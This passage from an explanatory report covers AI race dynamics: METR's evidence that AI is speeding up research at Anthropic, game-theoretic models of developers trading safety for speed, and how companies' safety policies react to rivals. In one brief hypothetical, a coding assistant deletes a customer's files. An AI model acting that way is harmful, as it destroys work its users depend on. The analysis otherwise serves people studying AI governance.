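K is total compute, which is assumed to double every six months. φ(F) is research productivity when AI has reached capability F, and it rises with F because more capable AI helps more with research. The exponent ε, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly progress responds to research compute.

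Under the first equation, any compute a company adds to research must come from customers or safety. Under the second, if a company halved its research share and ε were 0.5, capability progress would slow by 29%. Six months later, K would have doubled and the company would have as much research compute as before the cut. On these assumptions, a one-time shift of compute towards safety delays progress, but only a continuing shift keeps it slow. The doubling time and the exponent are illustrative and do not describe any particular company.

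### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with measurements of its base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained) from GPT-3.5 onwards. The measurements use log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, to show how well each model predicts code from OpenAI's internal codebase that it did not see in training. Pachocki wanted companies to use the measure for shared limits on development. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on the same code and reported a result close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi.

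| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki argues that these seemingly small differences came with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning steps. The model at 0.76 began to solve open problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. thezvi objects that everything about the models was improving at once, so the lower loss need not have caused the mathematical breakthrough.

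OpenAI's loss was about the same for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The models improved greatly in those years, so most of the gain must have come from post-training and reasoning, which this measure doesn't capture. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss dropped steeply. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict instead that the falls should get smaller, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss that training can still remove.

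In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the 2026 drop in loss mainly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to the automation of research, though he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. If he is right, the drop came largely from decisions people made years earlier, and a decision to slow down today might take as long to affect the loss. He also thinks AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, by analogy with what happened in mathematics.

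The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it, may also have distorted the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one makes longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the text equally well. The change could therefore have hidden some progress during the standstill after GPT-4. It could not explain the drop in 2026 if OpenAI kept using the new tokenizer.

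The choice of test text might explain some of the drop, because a model trained on more code will get better at predicting code without necessarily improving as much at anything else. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested measuring loss per byte of text, which would remove the problem with tokenizers but not the one with the choice of text.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's evidence from Anthropic covers more than pretraining. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to thezvi's account of the report, they held about 15 interviews and had access to benchmark scores of unreleased models and to records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though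 AI companies give it free use of their models.

The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest internal models, was 1.7. METR's overall estimate is that the pace on well-specified tasks has doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

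METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace and other causes add 0.2. AI's contribution ranges from 0.24 times the old pace at the low end of METR's range for the overall pace to 1.6 times at the high end. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, before AI became the main one.

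Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows why. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *k*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

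overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

If AI made the tasks it covers 12 times faster, it would have to cover about 55% of the work to double the overall pace. So the employees and METR could both be right, the employees about the tasks they had in mind and METR about the company.

Readers cannot check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It found no serious bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and is not confident in that finding.

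### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

METR acknowledges that the index measures tasks that a computer can grade, and that progress on messier work may be slower. La Nación's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster. Public data show a similar pattern but are inconclusive. Epoch AI found a speed-up since 2023 in three of four measures of AI capability and none in the fourth. It links the speed-up to reasoning models, but these arrived during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone cannot explain why Anthropic sped up after October 2025.

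Some economists suspect that spending explains more of the acceleration than AI does. Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. A company can also spend more on experiments, staff and running AI agents, and Anthropic's total compute bill nearly quadrupled in a year. Some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI may be what the economists credit to spending, since a company has to pay for the chips that run its AI agents.

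Naam's own objection is that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person four hours. In data that OpenAI and Google published on the tasks their own staff give to AI, the task length at the same success rate was about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the newest models, extrapolated from benchmarks, are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

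Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, which is harder to explain by differences in measurement. Even so, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and an assistant that handles many 16-minute jobs saves time even if it can't run a project.

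Direct tests of AI as a researcher were discouraging as late as the summer of 2026. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised record. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1%, so a human team might have achieved roughly 4% with the same budget. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

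*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies and concludes that AI agents could not yet do such research on their own. It also says that AI might speed up the field without that ability. Models had begun to do well on narrower questions of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. METR's estimate for October relies on still newer internal models, so the summer tests do not refute it, but they do make it more likely that the gains came from people using AI than from AI working alone.

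### Compute that buys labour

AI companies used to need both chips and researchers, and money could not quickly turn one into the other. That changes if AI does research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that if AI reached expert level in AI research at today's running costs, the compute that one frontier developer already has could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. However, some tasks might be hard to automate and hold up the rest. Tadepalli makes the related point that making AI cheaper eventually stops speeding up research if there are tasks that AI still cannot do.

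Amdahl's law also shows why companies would find it hard to stop halfway. If AI did its share of the work instantly, automating half of the work would double the pace, automating 80% would raise it fivefold, and going from 80% to 90% would double it again, to tenfold. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that with each step towards full automation, companies give up more by holding back, especially if they believe that an early lead could become permanent. But Anthropic's filing warns that AI-accelerated research may improve its models faster than the company can develop safety measures for them. thezvi reads the same filing as a plan to automate AI research, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

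Limits on chips still matter, even though the speed-up at Anthropic happened without faster growth in training compute. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company that cannot get more of them has a smaller workforce as well as less compute for training and experiments. But companies that already own large amounts of compute can move it from customers to research without buying anything or asking anyone's permission. A regulator can see a new data centre but not a change in how existing chips are used.

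Outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish, which varies by company. OpenAI released its loss figures even though Pachocki acknowledged that they would help competitors, and Microsoft followed. Critics have asked Anthropic for the same data. Anthropic's flotation opened its accounts, but thezvi notes that securities law may make it difficult to release the research data until 14 December, when the quiet period after the flotation ends.

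The public sees new models late. One model that METR examined finished training in July 2026, according to The Indian Express, and Anthropic had not released it when METR published its report in early November. At twice the earlier pace, those four months brought about as much progress as people outside the company were used to seeing in eight.

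## Mathematical models and experiments on technology races

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why companies may all keep going when they would all rather slow down.

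A developer can understand the danger of AI, want to be careful and still hurry. The usual explanation comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A developer that slows down gives up profit and perhaps its lead, and a rival that carries on may still cause a disaster.

### Two teams and one prize

Many later models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. Each team in their model has a level of skill, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down:

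score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have skills of 1.3 and 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 1. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it will drop every precaution for a chance of winning, which gives it a score of 1.0. The stronger team can set its safety level no higher than 0.3 without falling behind. It chooses 0.3 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing only its own choice.

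If enmity is 0.5, the stronger team can raise its safety to 0.6. The weaker team could still win by cutting its own safety below 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be less than 0.3. If it lets the stronger team win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to cut its safety. The chance of disaster falls to 40%, although neither team has become more skilled or more worried about AI.

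The table averages over all possible skills with µ = 2, using the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The first row shows most simply why extra teams add danger. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n* among *n* teams. Gain and loss balance at

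s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, the result is exactly 1. With five, it is 0.4, because each team is less likely to be the one that has to live with its own shortcuts.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of teams' skill can also add danger. A team that knows only its own skill takes large risks only if that skill is low, and low-skill teams seldom win. When all skills are public, even a very skilled leader takes risks if a rival is close behind. Extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team.

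### Does it help to know how far rivals have got?

If this result held for real companies, OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining loss would have been dangerous, since it showed rivals how close they were. But in the 2013 model, even the tiniest lead in score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for two states that race to build a dangerous military technology. If one state's score is ahead by *d*,

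chance that it wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A competitor with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1 and 95% of the time if *m* is 10. The 2013 model is the limiting case in which *m* is infinite.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by more. It also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.3 wins 86% of the time. Below that level, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that learn they are close.

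Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961, the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. The paper offers one historical case for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, so the cases illustrate the theory more than they test it.

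In both models, developers choose their precautions only once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. In a longer race, they can also use it to respond to each other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. More development raises a firm's profits but may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If another month of work would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, a firm gains by continuing even if its rival stops. Once the risk exceeds the percentage rise in profits, a firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too.

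Neither firm goes beyond that point if each sees immediately that the other has stopped, but both may race until disaster strikes if they find out slowly enough. If trust is so low that each firm thinks its rival will probably never stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, better monitoring can do harm at first, because a firm that can quickly confirm a rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

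A second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows firms to pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed share of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge. If that share is 60% and profits grow 10% a year when both firms race, profits grow 6% a year when both keep pace with safety knowledge. The firms give up four percentage points of growth by keeping pace, so both are better off doing so if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 4% a year.

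The firms may race even when both would be better off pacing themselves. They race when the risk is low and pace themselves without government intervention when it is high. In between, both outcomes are stable, and each firm races if it expects the other to. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Such delays are realistic, since Anthropic kept a finished model unreleased for months in 2026.

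### When regulation helps and when it harms

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a race needs outside control. They simulated 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and others start safely and then repeat their rival's last move. Unsafe developers work faster, by a factor of 1.5 in the main example, but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings.

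When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way, so the table leaves that income out. It shows each developer's expected reward per round, calculated from the model's payoffs, with the prize for a lone safe winner set to 1.

| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
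| 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 |

When the risk is 60%, each developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a rule that enforces safety makes both better off. When the risk is 90%, developers learn to be safe without a rule. When it is 20%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so a safety rule lowers their rewards.

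If unsafe developers move *v* times as fast as safe ones, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/*v*, but safe conduct spreads by imitation only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*v*). At *v* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and regulation helps when the risk is between them. This range is wider with more than two competitors. Han and colleagues also found that in very long races, developers are too cautious under some conditions, and a regulator should then encourage risk-taking.

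These limits depend on what counts as a loss, so they are not a guide for lawmakers. Welfare in the model is the developers' average reward, and the worst outcome for a developer is winning nothing. If an accident also hurts people outside the race, regulation is worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make the opposite assumption about losses, that the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. They model two states that can race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work) or pause. Based on surveys of researchers, they put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 15%. At that risk, even a state sure of winning would expect a net loss if the harm from a catastrophe were more than about 5.7 times the value of winning (0.85 / 0.15).

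When states think a disaster would be harmful enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it would be less harmful, they may need to trust each other before pausing, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races to catch up. At the lowest levels of harm, both race. Two of the paper's seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but the logic doesn't depend on their motives. With a risk of 15%, regulation would be inadvisable in a short race under the model of Han and colleagues, while a complete halt can be justified under this one. The models differ on how bad a disaster would be and for whom.

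### Experiments with people

Few researchers have tested these models on people. The most direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which analysed the choices of 338 online participants. Each participant played a company in a two-player race and saw the rival's moves, earnings and progress.

A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more each round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. The player in front received 100 units of play money, or both received 50 if they tied. A winner or a tied player could lose everything in a setback. The maximum risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who had made unsafe moves in half the rounds faced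 half the maximum risk.

Two players who always chose Safe would each expect to earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect 61 at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Participants nevertheless chose Unsafe often in every group. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered hypotheses, players were no more cautious at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

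The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe, depending on the statistical model.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one in front was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, being ahead slightly increased the estimated chance of choosing Unsafe again.

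Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people act less safely than they would have alone. Setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the fear about AI is that they would hurt everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits. They also acknowledge that a rival's move may not have caused the response that followed it.

Researchers have also replaced the human players with language models. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the models differed in how they responded to risk and to opponents. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game, and rewording the task without changing its meaning could change how they played. We can learn little from these results about how executives behave.

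War games are more realistic than experiments but less controlled. In some, participants play governments and AI companies in a race, but the organisers mainly want to explore possible futures and make people aware of the risks. The research organisation RAND reported on four runs of one scenario, but it concerned the response to a crisis rather than a race. Participants advised the US president on a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. Without a comparison group that plays the same scenario with no rival, a war game can suggest how a race might go wrong but not how often competition is the reason. The evidence from people is therefore thin and comes almost entirely from one short online game.

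### The race to the top

The 2013 model leads almost automatically to a race to the bottom, because each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit and only the team that finishes first is rewarded. Amodei's "race to the top" is inconsistent with both assumptions. If customers prefer safer products and scarce researchers prefer safer employers, a careful company gains revenue and talent, and its rivals copy its practices to win them back.

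Han and colleagues' model can be used to calculate how strong such a preference would have to be. In their long races, everyday sales matter more than the final prize, and an unsafe developer may be found out and lose its sales for the round. If we use their standard values and ignore setbacks and the prize, two safe developers each earn 1 unit a round. A developer that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 2.4 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of being found out. Cutting corners therefore earns less than safety when *q* exceeds 58%, and above that level safety is also the better response to an unsafe rival.

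In a short race, being found out hardly matters, because the prize is worth far more than one round of sales. Real AI companies are somewhere in between, since they have large sales now and hope for far larger ones later.

Customers also punish some failures more than others. A business that buys a coding assistant will notice if it deletes files, but has little reason to check whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. Competition should therefore spread reliability and visible safeguards more easily than slower development, since a slower company has a less capable product to sell. Some researchers, by contrast, care about harm to outsiders.

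Telling which race is under way requires knowing what companies do when safety measures lose them time or revenue. In a race to the bottom, companies shorten testing when a rival catches up, and a company that adopts a costly safeguard loses business until it drops the safeguard. In a race to the top, that company attracts customers and recruits, and its rivals soon adopt the safeguard without a legal requirement. Copying alone is little evidence of a race to the top, because several companies may react to the same accident or adopt a practice once it becomes cheap. The most informative cases are safeguards that delay a release or turn away paying customers. Both races can also happen at once, if companies improve the safeguards on their products but spend less time studying the next model.

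### What the models predict for advocacy

In the first example, the teams have skills of 1.3 and 1.0 and an enmity of 1. If an adviser persuades the stronger team to adopt complete safety, its score falls to 0.3 and it loses. If the weaker team doesn't notice and still takes no precautions, disaster becomes certain. If it does notice, it can raise its own safety to almost 0.7 and still win, which lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to about 30%. The persuaded team no longer builds the AI, so its precautions affect the risk only through how its rival responds.

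Persuading the weaker team works better than persuading the stronger one. In this model, the leader hurries because of the team behind it. If that team visibly commits itself to complete safety, its score falls to 0, and the leader can be completely safe and still win. Campaigners, however, tend to put pressure on market leaders. The advantage of persuading a follower is less clear when several followers are close together, because another one can take its place.

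Advice can also change the rewards of racing by reducing enmity, which makes a rival's victory easier to accept, or by convincing competitors that a disaster would be worse than they thought. Having fewer competitors would usually help too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of work. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Warning those firms about the danger would change little, since they already act against their common interest. Policies that could help in some circumstances include mergers, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit to restraint.

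Public statements are most likely to slow a race when both racing and pacing are stable. A public promise or an open letter could then work without changing anybody's profits, if it convinced each developer that the others would slow down too. It would need to reach all the main rivals at about the same time, and they would need some way to check on one another. Where the risk to the developers themselves is low, the same promise would have no lasting effect, because each of them would gain by breaking it.

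## How AI companies behave when safety and competition conflict

The race models predict that a developer will cut its precautions when a rival comes close, and that it may hold back if it expects its rivals to hold back too. The conduct of AI companies since 2022 offers a rough test of these predictions. The most useful cases are those where a company had stated its plans before a rival's product appeared, because the earlier plans suggest what the company would have done without that product.

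### Releases after a rival's product

Google is the clearest example of this conflict. By 2021 it had built LaMDA, a language model for conversation, but did not open it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told employees that wrong answers could hurt the company's reputation and that it was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup". That month, according to the New York Times, Google's management declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned faster reviews of new products and said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February and opened it to the public in March.

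Google already had the technology and had given a reason for holding it back, but it changed its position within weeks of a rival's success. The immediate effect was on the release of existing technology. In April 2023, Google also merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which may have affected how fast it developed new technology.

The American response to DeepSeek is harder to interpret. In January 2025, the Chinese company released R1, a free reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. On 27 January, as the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released a model called o3-mini. It had said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so the timing is not clear evidence of a reaction to DeepSeek.

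DeepSeek more plausibly influenced the steps that OpenAI had not previously announced. In February, OpenAI began showing users more of its models' written reasoning, as R1 already did in full. In March, it promised a model with downloadable weights. It postponed that model in July for more safety tests and released it in August, so competition may have prompted a release that safety testing then delayed. Meta and Microsoft kept their spending plans even though investors had begun to question them.

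OpenAI declared its own "code red" in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. In a memo that several newspapers reported, Altman told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to postpone work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the model had been in development for months and that the code red did not explain the release date. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but a model of this kind takes longer to build than the ten days between the memo and the release. As the newspapers described the memo, Altman moved staff from other products, not from safety work.

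Competition affects prices just as quickly. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September 2026, two months after OpenAI cut its own prices by a factor of five, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months for that model and found some dangerous capabilities only after two. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said automated tests had made its work more efficient. Both could be true. Shorter testing need not mean less safety, because a company that releases several models a year has less to learn about each one than it had about GPT-4. But automated tests are poor at finding dangers that nobody has thought of, and GPT-4's testers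 needed two months to find some of that model's dangerous capabilities. The Decoder noted that OpenAI rewrote its safety policy shortly after these reports.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

The new version of that policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), took effect on 15 April. It sets out which dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for and what safeguards it requires before release. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledged the adjustment publicly, judged that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still kept its safeguards "at a level more protective".

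The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once somebody has released a system that helps people make weapons, a similar system from OpenAI may add little to the danger, so the condition would be easiest to meet in the situation OpenAI wrote the clause for. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, the minimum for OpenAI's safeguards also depends on the least careful company. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and the rival's rated 3, OpenAI could go down to 4, and a third company with the same rule could do the same.

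Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among the critics of the new framework. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed in advance what a company under pressure might otherwise do quietly, and outsiders can hold it to its promise to acknowledge any adjustment. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI has ever lowered them for this reason.

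### Anthropic's promise to stop

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised more than the current one. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, it committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This commitment applied regardless of what anyone else did.

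Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do in any case from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" "unilaterally". The company attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused and others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The race models contain the same argument.

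Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in a remark that PC Gamer quotes. Executives rarely attribute a weaker safety commitment to their rivals so openly, though blaming rivals does make the decision look less like a choice. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others continue, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of a conflict between safety and competition.

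Three conditional commitments took the promise's place:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits itself to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as long as that takes |
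| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

A "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or that helps to double the pace of AI progress. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled, mostly thanks to AI. This is close to the second criterion, so the commitments have practical relevance.

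None of these commitments covers the case in which Anthropic is level with a rival that takes fewer precautions. This may well be the usual case, since the leading American companies are seldom far apart. Anthropic writes only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such situations. Its commitment to match careful competitors could sustain restraint in the race models, because it rewards rivals for slowing down. But the commitment requires strong evidence about every competitor, which companies seldom have about one another.

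Some retreats from the original policy had reasons other than competition. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level without fully defining the fourth, which it had promised in 2023 to do first. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Its change log gives technical reasons for several revisions. For example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter one had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Such reasons may be sincere even if the changes also help the company release models sooner. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also stopped requiring the third level's security to prevent theft by sophisticated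 insiders, arguing that the dangers at that level did not depend on such thefts.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both make the company's precautions depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival is reckless, while Anthropic will raise its own if its rivals are careful.

### Models held back from customers

Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. The example that set it back the most is probably Mythos, a model so good at hacking that in April 2026 Anthropic called it too dangerous for the public. The company held it back from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

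Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing suggests why such a delay is costly. More than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so four months is a large part of the period when a model earns the most. Yeni Şafak, citing Epoch AI, reports that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. By the end of the delay, customers may have a free alternative as good as the delayed model was at the start.

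The loss does not show in Anthropic's accounts, however. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, even though it held Mythos back for much of that quarter. Perhaps revenue would have grown faster with Mythos on sale, or perhaps the company had too few chips to serve more customers. The delay also did not fully contain the model, because an unauthorised group got access to it on the day Anthropic announced it.

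In October, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Calvin's charges included the dropped promise, $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on AI-accelerated research. Amodei cited costly choices Anthropic had made, including delaying Mythos, strictly filtering biological questions and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these choices came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make them, in ways the public could not see. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can give up sales for safety and still spend most of its money on getting ahead.

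In November 2026, Anthropic also postponed the general release of some newer models until it had better safeguards against misuse, as Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports. The delay turns away paying customers, so it is better evidence of restraint than a safeguard that costs nothing. But it doesn't restrict Anthropic's own researchers. A company can use a withheld model internally to build the next one, so its capability progress need not slow.

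### The delayed training run

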